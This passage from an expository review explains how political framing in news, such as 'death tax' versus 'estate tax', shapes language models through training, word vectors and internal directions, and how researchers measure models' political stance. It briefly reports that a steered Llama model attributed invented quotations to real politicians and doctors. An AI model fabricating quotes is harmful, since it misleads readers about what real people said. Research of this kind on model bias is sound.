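Researchers can also look for each side's vocabulary directly by comparing how often the two sides use a phrase. Suppose right-leaning outlets use a phrase 90 times per million words and left-leaning outlets use it 10 times. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 90 ÷ 10, is about 2.2. Swapping the figures would give −2.2, and equal use would give 0.

This log ratio is unreliable for rare phrases. A phrase that appears nine times on the right and once on the left also scores 2.2, although a single extra article could change the score considerably. One that appears three times on the right and never on the left has an infinite score. Researchers usually address this by smoothing, or adding a small number to every count before taking the ratio. They can then divide the result by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. For smoothed counts *a* and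 *b*, the standard error is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). The table shows the results for a million words from each side, with 1 added to every count.

| Uses on the right | Uses on the left | Log ratio | Smoothed log ratio | Divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0 | infinite | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Only the most frequent phrase is still convincing, and someone who searches through thousands of phrases should be suspicious of the one that scores 2.1, because many will reach that level by luck. Arora and colleagues used a more refined method of this kind, called Fightin' Words, to compare the vocabulary of different groups of articles. Roy and Goldwasser instead discarded any phrase that appeared in fewer than 0.02 percent of paragraphs. They used a similar ratio to connect a phrase *g* with a frame *f*:

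> I(g, f) = log [ P(g | f) ÷ P(g) ]

Roy and Goldwasser gave a phrase a high score for a frame when it was more common in paragraphs with that frame than in the articles as a whole. The score is like the conditional associations a language model learns, except that it connects a phrase with a frame instead of a judgement. They then grouped the phrases by hand into subframes, such as "minimum wage" and "salary stagnation" within the economic frame. These phrases appeared in only 11 to 16 percent of paragraphs, so the researchers also trained a model to recognise the subframes in other wording.

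A high score shows that two groups of texts differ but not why. With "death tax" and "estate tax", the difference reflects a choice of words. But most phrases that separate left from right have no such synonym, and one side may use a phrase more because it covers that subject more. Some distinctive phrases are left over from the web pages the articles appeared on, such as "click get" and "news app" in the lists that Arora and colleagues produced.

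### Villains, headlines and persuasion techniques

Other researchers label something closer to a moral judgement. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions*, Frermann, Li and colleagues (2023) had four annotators read 428 British and American articles about climate change and name any hero, villain and victim in each. A villain is whoever the article presents as responsible for the problem, so the label combines two parts of Entman's definition, the cause and the moral judgement, and shows which side the article takes. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to cast environmental activists and climate legislation as villains, and industry as a hero or victim, while left-leaning outlets mostly cast industry as the villain.

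These labels are harder to assign. Alpha was 0.52 for yes-or-no questions about frames, such as whether the story contains a moral message, and 0.40 for whether a given role was present at all. When at least two annotators agreed that an article had a particular role, such as a villain, they used exactly the same words to name who filled it only 41 percent of the time. "The government" and "ministers" would count as a mismatch, so actual agreement is somewhat higher.

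The Gun Violence Frames Corpus contains only headlines, which makes it easier to label, but a headline doesn't show most of what an article stresses or omits. According to Akter and Anastasopoulos, the corpus has ten frames specific to the gun violence debate. Kunjar and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached F1 scores of no more than 0.6 to 0.7 on it and struggled with nuanced or emotional headlines. Smaller models trained for the task often did better.

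BASIL, a corpus of news articles that Lisa Fan and colleagues released in 2019, separates bias in wording from bias in content. If a reporter wrote that migrants had "swamped" a town, an annotator would mark "swamped" as lexical bias. If the reporter added that a migrant from the same town was once convicted of theft, the annotator would mark that sentence as informational bias, because the fact seems to be included only to sway the reader. Fan and colleagues found more informational than lexical bias in the corpus, so a model trained on biased articles may be learning from the added facts as much as from the wording.

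Teams in SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition for language software, had to detect frames and persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, in news articles in nine languages. The organisers adapted the 15 framing dimensions for the task. Daffara and colleagues criticise the organisers for not reporting how well the annotators agreed and not checking whether the American categories suited the other countries.

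### Moral vocabulary

Counting moral words takes much less work than labelling roles, but a passage can contain such words without moralising. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 3,000 words that can indicate morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt", and used it to collect 11,503 short German passages from newspapers, parliamentary debates, books and online discussions. Annotators then decided whether each passage was moralising, which meant using a moral value to support a demand. By this definition, a passage that attacks a mayor for staying silent about child poverty is moralising, but one that describes researchers collecting data on child poverty is not.

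Most of the passages did not qualify as moralising, although every one contained a word from the list. Two annotators agreed fairly well on which passages did, with a kappa of 0.71. But three experts reread the test-set passages that the annotators had labelled neutral and found another 278 that moralised. About half of the demands in the corpus were implicit. For example, "Women still earn less than men" can amount to a demand for equal pay.

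Becker and colleagues also compared people with five language models on 150 passages. The students on the project labelled 23 to 24 percent of the passages as moralising, the experts 38 percent on average, and the models 59 percent. The models often mislabelled neutral descriptions or quotations that contained words such as "duty" and "responsibility", and they missed demands that the writer had only implied. A simple count of moral words would make the same mistakes more often, and in a training corpus it would barely distinguish a court report from an angry editorial.

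In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each news story and reduce it to two or three keywords. The stories were about artificial intelligence and came from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Log-odds ratios, which are similar to the log ratio above, showed that "risk", "greed" and "exploitation" were typical of North American stories. These keywords may partly reflect a generally negative tone, since North American news was more negative on other subjects too. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for each article's general tone. The two models also ranked the keywords quite differently, with a similarity of 0.32 for the top ten, where 1 means identical.

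### Political lean

The most direct way to find which side an article takes is to have a language model rate it. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate more than 140,000 articles from ten large news outlets on a scale from −5 to +5, based on how far each agreed with the views or concerns of Democrats or Republicans. The model rated tone separately and was not given the name of the outlet. Repeated ratings of 50 articles were almost identical, although this shows only that the model is consistent. The researchers also report that human raters agreed substantially with its scores.

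Lean, like the labels Ceron and colleagues gave to training documents, measures slant and not framing alone. GPT-4o tended to rate articles that support social justice movements as leaning Democratic, even when they neither praised nor criticised a party, because it associated the subject with Democrats. Haider and colleagues did not rate the lean of single sentences because such ratings seemed unreliable, so the score doesn't identify which words made an article lean.

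They also doubt that anyone can draw a clean line between framing and selection. A journalist who stresses inflation and leaves out high employment has framed the economy negatively, and has also selected one set of facts over another. Their data still allow a closer comparison than most, because the system groups articles about the same event and lists the facts that several outlets reported. A researcher could compare how two outlets lean on one event and check which of those facts each left out. If the outlets reported the same facts and still leaned differently, wording and emphasis would be the most likely explanation.

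## How associations between words and judgements enter a model

A model learns to associate "death tax" with hostility to the tax only because the association helps it predict the next word. The pretraining corpus has no labels identifying frames or the articles that favour a policy.

### The next-word loss

A model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

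> L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

Suppose "The death tax is" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed by "unfair" 90 times and "fair" 10 times. If the model gives "unfair" a probability of q and "fair" the rest, these 100 places add this much to the loss:

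> −90 log q − 10 log(1 − q)

The sum is smallest at q = 0.9, where it is 32.5. A model that gave both words equal probability would score 69.3, and one that gave "unfair" a probability of 0.99 would score 47.0. The loss therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the corpus and away from both neutrality and overconfidence.

The same holds for any context. The ideal prediction is a ratio of counts:

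> p(next token | context) = times the token follows the context ÷ times the context occurs

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses the average loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and those in the data (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The formula is the same for facts and judgements, so a model learns to put "unfair" after "The death tax is" just as it learns to put "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

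Real models only approximate these ratios. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared them with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. The predictions matched the corpus almost perfectly for 20 percent of the contexts tested but were far off for many others. Izzo deliberately included many short and frequent strings, so the 20 percent figure does not describe ordinary text. Larger models generally came closer. The models had particular trouble with frequent contexts that many different words can follow, and a common political phrase is probably one of these. A model may therefore learn which words tend to follow "the death tax" without reproducing their exact proportions.

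Counting also stops being useful as contexts get longer. Izzo points out that a string of 20 or more tokens rarely occurs twice in a corpus, except in duplicated text. A model therefore has to predict a new article from features it shares with earlier ones, such as subject, style and loaded words. An association learned from one set of articles carries over to unseen text through these shared features.

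### A toy corpus on one tax

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 articles about the same tax on inheritance. Each article uses one name for the tax throughout and ends with a one-word verdict, "fair" or "unfair".

| Name used | Favour the tax | Oppose it | Total | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax | 420 | 180 | 600 | 0.70 |
| death tax | 40 | 360 | 400 | 0.10 |
| All articles | 460 | 540 | 1,000 | 0.46 |

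A model that did not use the name would do best by predicting "fair" with a probability of 0.46 every time, for an average loss of 0.690 per verdict. A model that used it would predict 0.70 or 0.10, depending on the name, and lower the average loss to 0.497. Training therefore favours learning the association.

Once the model has learned this association, its answer depends on which name the user gives the tax. The probability of "fair" is 0.70 when the question mentions the estate tax and 0.10 when it mentions the death tax, a difference of 0.60 due to wording.

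Its default lean is what it predicts when the question uses neither name, as in "Is the tax on inherited wealth fair?" No article in the corpus uses that phrase, so the counts do not settle the answer. It depends on how far the model treats the question as the start of an "estate tax" article or a "death tax" article. If it weighs them by their numbers in the corpus, the result is the overall share:

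> 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46

But "tax on inherited wealth" is a dry phrase, and the model may have learned that dry phrases go with "estate tax". If it gives articles that use "estate tax" a weight of 0.9, the probability of "fair" rises to 0.64. By default, the model would be more likely than not to call the tax fair, even though most of the articles opposed it. The overall balance of a corpus therefore doesn't reliably predict a model's default lean.

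A default lean can also exist without a response to wording, and vice versa. If 276 of the 600 "estate tax" articles and 184 of the 400 "death tax" articles favoured the tax, the share in favour would still be 0.46 overall and would also be 0.46 under each name, so changing the name would have no effect. A corpus with 500 articles of each type, 80 percent in favour under one name and 20 percent under the other, would have no overall lean but the same gap of 0.60 between the names, which a test that asked only plain questions would miss.

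The way a model chooses its answer can exaggerate a small lean. If a model gives "fair" a probability of 0.46 and picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will answer "fair" about 46 times in 100. If it always picks the most probable word, it will answer "unfair" every time.

People who already opposed the tax probably chose the name "death tax", and the toy corpus does not show that the name turned anyone against it. Minimizing the loss teaches the model the association either way, because the name helps predict a writer's opinion whether it caused that opinion or only reflects it. Real "death tax" articles would also contain other clues, such as stories of families who had to sell a farm, and the model's answers alone would not show how much each clue contributed.

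### Connotation in word vectors

A model first represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Tokens that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. A word's surroundings depend on both what it refers to (its denotation) and the attitudes and associations it carries (its connotation). "Estate tax" and "death tax" both appear near "inheritance" because of what they refer to, but each also appears near other words that its users favour.

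Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, found political associations in word2vec, an older and much simpler system that learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. They trained it on speeches in the US Congress from 1981 to 2011 and, separately, on political articles from 383 news outlets. For strongly partisan words in the news articles, about two thirds of the ten words with the closest vectors had the same political leaning. The words closest to "deficit" were all ones that right-leaning outlets used more.

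The researchers then tried to separate the two kinds of meaning. They trained one network to transform the vectors so that another program could no longer predict the politics of the source, and a second network to keep the politics and discard the rest. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the largest set of congressional speeches, the similarity between "estate tax" and "death tax" was 0.96 in the original vectors, 0.96 in the version without politics, and about −0.02 in the version that kept only the politics. Two terms can therefore look like near-synonyms in ordinary vectors even though the small difference between them reflects who uses each one.

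The separation worked less well on news, where the pair's similarity in the political version fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, possibly because the news labels described whole outlets, whereas the congressional labels gave each speaker's party. When Webson and colleagues used the vectors with the politics removed in a news search engine, right-leaning queries no longer returned mostly right-leaning articles, but the share of relevant results among the top ten fell from 78 to 37 percent in a small test. Much of what distinguished the parties' vocabularies evidently also helped to identify the subject.

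Today's models still store connotation in their word vectors. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared the vectors of 301 words in Google's Gemma 3 models with ratings from 1,750 Americans on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel. They placed each word on a scale by measuring how far its vector pointed from the words at one end towards their opposites at the other. The correlations between these positions and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

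Shifting a word on one scale also moved it on related scales. When the researchers moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call winter kind. The effect was generally larger when the two scales were more closely aligned. By the same logic, a group's name that picks up one hostile association in training may pick up related ones. The study did not test political vocabulary directly. It left out the scale from liberal to conservative because people's ratings varied too much, and the one from deserving to undeserving because there were too few pairs of opposites to define it.

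Word vectors are only the first step in a large language model. A phrase such as "death tax" normally has no vector of its own, because the tokenizer splits it into at least two tokens, each of which also appears in unrelated text. The model's layers, the successive calculations between input and prediction, have to build the phrase's connotation from these tokens and their context. Webson and colleagues avoided this problem by joining such phrases into single words before training.

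### Repetition and uniform phrasing

News text is more repetitive than most writing because many outlets reprint the same agency reports and politicians repeat the same slogans. If 30 newspapers reprint one article and the developers do not remove the copies, its wording counts 30 times in the loss. This repetition makes the model more likely to reproduce the exact wording, but it is less clear whether it also strengthens the judgement behind the words.

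*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the two halves of a factual relation, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in the training text of three models. The more often they did, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly, meaning that one fixed linear calculation leads from one half to the other. Above a certain frequency, a linear representation was very likely even early in training. The same may be true of a label and a judgement that often appear together, but the study did not test this.

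Uniform phrasing seems to add less to a model than its effect on the loss suggests. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) took an early version of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and trained copies of it further on different texts. One copy trained on short statements such as "Stealing is wrong", another on fables and fairy tales, and a third on the writings of Charles Darwin. The loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the short statements, because the model memorised the template, but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the fables.

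Reblitz-Richardson then tested each copy with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a distinction in a model's internal activity. The probes separated moral from neutral sentences about equally well in all three copies, with a best accuracy of 74 or 75 percent. But with random noise added to the activity, they failed at the lowest noise level in the copy trained on the repeated statements. After a correction for differences in the scale of the activity, that copy tolerated a noise level of 1.37, compared with 1.75 for the fables copy and 1.87 for the Darwin copy.

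The gap between the statements and the fables was barely large enough to rule out chance. Darwin's prose did as well as the fables, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in template text than of a benefit from moral stories. If it holds for larger models and for news, a slogan repeated word for word would teach a model to complete the slogan, while varied articles with the same judgement might have more effect on how it handles new cases.

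### Moral directions inside models

Each layer of a language model also represents a token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If a model's activity on texts about cruelty tends to lie in one region and its activity on other texts in another, the line between the two averages gives a direction:

> v = average activity on one kind of text − average activity on the other

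To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add some amount of it to the model's activity h while it is producing an answer. This is called steering:

> h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the activity towards the first kind of text, and a negative α pushes it away.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for directions for the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models and their assistant versions, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they used about 200 one-sentence scenes in which someone violates it, such as a girl who laughs at a classmate for forgetting her lines. They contrasted these with scenes in which someone merely breaks a social convention. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

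All five directions separated the texts to some degree in every base model. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 on a scale comparable to Cohen's d, so some directions were weak. In the median base model, a post about authority scored higher than a comparison text about 61 percent of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from whichever layer separated the texts best.

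Since the base models had no post-training, they must have learned these distinctions in pretraining. The effect of post-training on the distinctions varied by developer. For example, it widened the gap for care in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.35 but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Steering changed the models' answers to a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The researchers chose which layer to steer partly by how well it responded, but the consistency is still good evidence that the directions affect what the models say about morality. Steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the shifts were not simply the result of general damage to the models.

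The link to politics was much weaker. Among people, concern for care tends to go with liberal views and respect for authority with conservative ones. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care and asked them to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Only 4 of the 14 moved in the liberal direction. The researchers suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that post-training teaches assistants not to state their politics. But post-training cannot explain why 4 of the 7 base models moved in the conservative direction. A model's moral foundations are therefore a poor substitute for measuring its position on a policy.

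### When moral distinctions appear in training

OLMo-2's developers published versions of the model from throughout its early training, so researchers can see when moral distinctions appear. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations on 37 early versions of the 1B model. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral counterparts, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Accuracy rose from chance to 73 percent after 1,000 training steps and 97 percent after 5,000. By then the model had been trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, about half a percent of the total for the finished version.

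Each probe also gives a direction, and the six directions became more similar early in training. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell slowly to 0.29. In the finished model it was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions, such as past versus present tense. The model thus represents the foundations as different but related. The similarity may reflect emotional charge, because betrayal, for example, is upsetting as well as wrong. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would separate emotion from moral judgement.

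Each foundation had 32 pairs of sentences for training and 8 for testing. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers to fit to just 64 sentences, which makes high accuracy easy to reach. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs, the directions were reasonably stable in the middle and later layers but less so in the early layers. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The study found no sign of this grouping, but with only six foundations, the test could not have given a statistically significant result.

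Detecting "betrayed" may require little more than recognising a loaded word. Reblitz-Richardson's study of noise also used pairs whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. Probes reached 70 percent accuracy on these pairs at around training step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for loaded words. This order alone proves little, since a simple word-counting program also did worse on the contextual pairs.

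A stricter test trained the probe on three types of sentence and tried it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the word-counting program. Even a small model therefore learns moral distinctions that do not depend on particular words. It would need such distinctions to learn from emphasis framing as well as from loaded vocabulary.

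A base model may have absorbed more about moral judgements than its answers to direct questions show. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four base models on 2,024 everyday claims, for example that it is polite to quit a job without notice. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance. The researchers then searched, without using any human answers, for the set of true and false labels that each model could best predict from one another. These labels agreed with human judgements at least 81 percent of the time for every model. However, the claims came from public collections that may have been in the training data, and most people agree about them, unlike claims about immigration or taxation.

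### A partisan direction

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, searched for a political direction in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. She gave it 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. When Tam asked the model to name the party, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Some of the difference between 94.5 and 64.4 percent arises because tweets with no political content, such as holiday greetings, are counted differently in the two figures, but the difference also suggests that the model represents more about an author's politics than its answers show.

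Steering along this direction changed how the model completed 150 unfinished sentences, mostly about disputed issues. For "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for a fairer and more effective system, while steering equally far right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a 15-dollar minimum wage, the left-leaning completion cited the Economic Policy Institute on workers' gains, and the right-leaning one cited the Cato Institute on the cost to families. The model also attributed invented quotations to real politicians and doctors. Its suggestions for the best places to move to changed too, with Austin and Portland on one side and Oklahoma City and Omaha on the other, but its advice on buying a car didn't become noticeably partisan.

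Not every answer moved as expected. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and the push to the left produced an invented warning by Barack Obama against adding justices to the Supreme Court, a proposal supported mainly by Democrats. Tam describes the changes through examples and does not count how many of the 150 answers changed sides. Removing the direction did not reliably make the model neutral. It turned a description of Bernie Sanders into plain biography, but it also produced a description of Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Some of the model's political associations must therefore lie outside this one direction.

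The direction also combines framing with choice of subject, so it represents slant rather than framing alone. Tam broke the activity at layer 18 into narrower features and examined those that best predicted party. One responded to Republican attacks on the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. A single axis is also a simplification, since a person can be left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements to learn a separate direction for each dimension of political opinion.

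### What a direction proves

A direction shows that a model represents a distinction, and successful steering shows that moving along the direction changes its output, but neither shows that the model holds one of the views. A model trained on the toy corpus would probably have a direction for the difference between the two types of article, because it has to tell them apart to predict the text well. A model trained on the balanced corpus, which has 500 articles of each type and no overall lean, would need such a direction just as much.

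Steering also puts a model in an artificial state. Tam's pushes were 15 to 30 percent of the size of the model's activity at that layer, and an ordinary question may never shift the activity that far. To learn the model's default, a researcher would have to measure where its activity falls along the direction when it answers a plain question without steering. Even then, the neutral point is unclear, because the midpoint between Republican and Democratic tweets depends on which tweets the researcher collected.

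A direction also does not show where the model learned the distinction. Yu and colleagues found moral directions in base models, so these directions can come from pretraining. But a pretraining corpus contains novels, court rulings, religious texts and web forum arguments as well as news, and all of these connect words with judgements. Tam examined only an assistant, so her results cannot distinguish the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. To trace a direction to news, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in the news they trained on. Experiments with state media come closer to this.

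## How a model's moral and political stance is measured

To test whether different news gave two models different stances, researchers must first score the models' answers. They borrowed most of their methods from surveys of people, who often have a view on a policy before anyone asks. But a language model may take a side only because the question requires one, and may switch sides if the wording changes.

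### Questionnaires, voting advice and surveys

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The result therefore depends on the designers' view of which answers are left-wing.

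Voting-advice websites avoid this problem. Before an election, they ask parties and voters about the same policy statements and show each voter which parties gave similar answers. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, collected 239 such statements from seven European countries. Annotators marked which statements were for or against each of eight kinds of policy, such as restrictive migration policy. A model's stance on one of these is in effect:

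> stance = share of statements for the policy that the model endorses − share of statements against it that the model endorses

A model that endorses 8 of 10 statements for restricting migration and 1 of 5 against it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that agrees with every statement scores 1 − 1 = 0.

According to Ceron and colleagues, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used opinion surveys in 2023 to compare models with the public. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer option and compared that distribution with people's answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether gun laws should be stricter. If 55 percent of all Americans and 85 percent of Democrats say yes, the model is 15 points above the first group and 15 points below the second, so whether it looks biased depends on the comparison group.

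### Forced choices

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In 10 of them, the prompt pushed the model to pick one of the test's four options. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and no model gave one for more than about three quarters of the statements. Of 100 invalid answers they read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were refusals. Stronger instructions, including a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, made GPT-3.5 choose an option at least 80% of the time but had almost no effect on GPT-4.

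A model that picks the same side every time in a forced-choice test has some lean in its probabilities. But the test is a poor guide to the model's default behavior, because a user who asked the same question without forcing a choice would usually get an answer that presents both sides.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and another model, Mistral 7B, write about each statement, for instance in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it chose an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote a text. No statement moved the other way. Both tasks required a clear stance, so the difference came from the format. This one-way shift looks more like the result of a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements than of a political view. It still moved the models' overall positions, mostly towards the economic right and the libertarian end.

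### Paraphrase and negation

Small changes to the question also affected the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its score moved 1.7 points to the left and 2.5 points towards the libertarian end, on scales that run from −10 to 10. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's map for 2020. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

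To address this problem, Ceron and colleagues wrote three paraphrases, a negated version and an opposite version of every statement. They also used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a stance only if it was clearly different from an even split and held across all the changes of wording. The table shows how well answers to the original statements agreed with answers to the altered ones, measured by Cohen's kappa. A high kappa is good for paraphrases, which should leave the answer unchanged, and a strongly negative kappa is good for negations and opposites, which should reverse it.

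| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The students were not perfectly consistent either, but giving the same answer to opposite proposals can be reasonable. Someone who wants taxes to stay as they are can reject both a rise and a cut. The models were much less consistent than the students, and a model that accepts both a proposal and its negation has no stance on that proposal to measure.

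On the statements that passed every test, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The medium-sized and large models favoured the welfare state and a liberal society, but most of them also favoured law and order, which is usually a right-wing position. They generally had no clear stance on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that a left-wing lean is reliable only in models with at least 20 billion parameters. All these models are several generations old, and reliability improved with size, so current models probably answer more consistently.

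Some researchers still defend the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the format leaves out much of what a model might write, but defends it as a consistent way to compare many models and cites David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different tests. The wording experiment partly supports this, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map throughout. But a model's habit of agreeing with statements could affect several questionnaires at once, so similar results across them are weaker evidence than they seem. Knowing which way a model leans is also not enough for a training experiment, which has to detect a change. If replacing one verb moves a model by two points, a one-point shift after training on slanted news means little unless the researcher used the same set of wordings before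 and after.

### Base models

Base models are even harder to test because they do not reliably follow instructions and may respond to a survey question with another survey question. Ceron and colleagues tried several and got no reliable answers, so they could not tell whether the leanings they found came from pretraining or post-training. However, Ceron's later study of training data did obtain stances from base models.

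Reading the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options produces a number even if the model would almost never write any of them. That number may partly reflect a preference for the first option or the more common word. Finding no stance can also be misleading, since Alizadeh and colleagues' indirect method recovered moral judgements that direct questions had missed.

### Scoring what a model writes

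Some of the same researchers gave the fullest reply to these objections in *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They started with 1.77 million messages that people had sent to chatbots and drew from them 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", keeping the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one. Combined with the templates, these make about 2.5 million prompts.

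They tested eight models on 1,000 of the templates, with five answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled every answer as "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral", "mostly con", "only con" or a refusal. "Mostly pro" means the text praises the issue but briefly mentions a drawback. Two researchers labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on only 14. Llama's labels matched theirs less well, with an F1 of 0.77, but it almost never labelled a text in favour as one against. The score is the share of texts in favour minus the share against, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A model that wrote 60 texts in favour, 20 against and 20 neutral would score 0.4.

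The neutral prompts measure a model's default stance. On more than 70 percent of the issues, each model's texts got the same label at least half the time. For GPT-4o-mini this was true of 180 issues, and it took a side on 111 of them. Some of those 111 are subjects such as domestic violence, on which few people would want a balanced essay. GPT-4o-mini nearly always stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions. The positive and negative prompts measure how far a model imitates the user's stance, and GPT-4o-mini wrote what the user wanted on most issues. The more it favoured something by default, the less readily it wrote a purely critical text about it when asked.

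Even realistic prompts contain some framing. One of the issues that GPT-4o-mini supported most strongly was "helping the homeless", a phrase that few people would oppose. "Spending on homelessness" might have scored lower, just as Rasinski's respondents were less generous towards "welfare" than towards "assistance to the poor".

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17. The average gap between models and voters was about 0.3 for Democrats and 0.8 for Republicans. The models still differed from Democrats on the death penalty, where Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04) and the models scored around −0.5. The voters were volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics, but models leaned the same way as in the questionnaires,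 on a very different task.

### American and Chinese issues in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted this method to issues from the news. They grouped 13,374 articles by subject and chose 30 issues about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. Then they gave two American and two Chinese models the same 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese.

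All four models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The share of "only pro" texts on Chinese issues rose from 10.9 to 30.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 7.0 to 16.7 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3. GPT-4o-mini's texts on Xi Jinping's approach to governance were mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese. Chinese models were also more favourable to China than American models were, and American models were more favourable to the United States. Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and developer country as the distance between two sets of labels, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On average, switching language had a slightly larger effect (0.066) than switching between American and Chinese models (0.056).

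The language effect is more informative for the study of news framing. American and Chinese models differ in many ways, including their post-training, but here the same model with the same parameters gave different answers depending on the language. Conditional associations would produce this result if the Chinese text in the corpus describes China more favourably, which Lim and Röttger consider plausible. However, they could not inspect the training data, and developers may also have post-trained the models differently in each language. A model's scores on the two sets of issues also do not show which country it prefers, because American outlets supplied subjects such as Chinese cyber-espionage and Chinese outlets supplied subjects such as American gun violence.

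### Tone and emphasis

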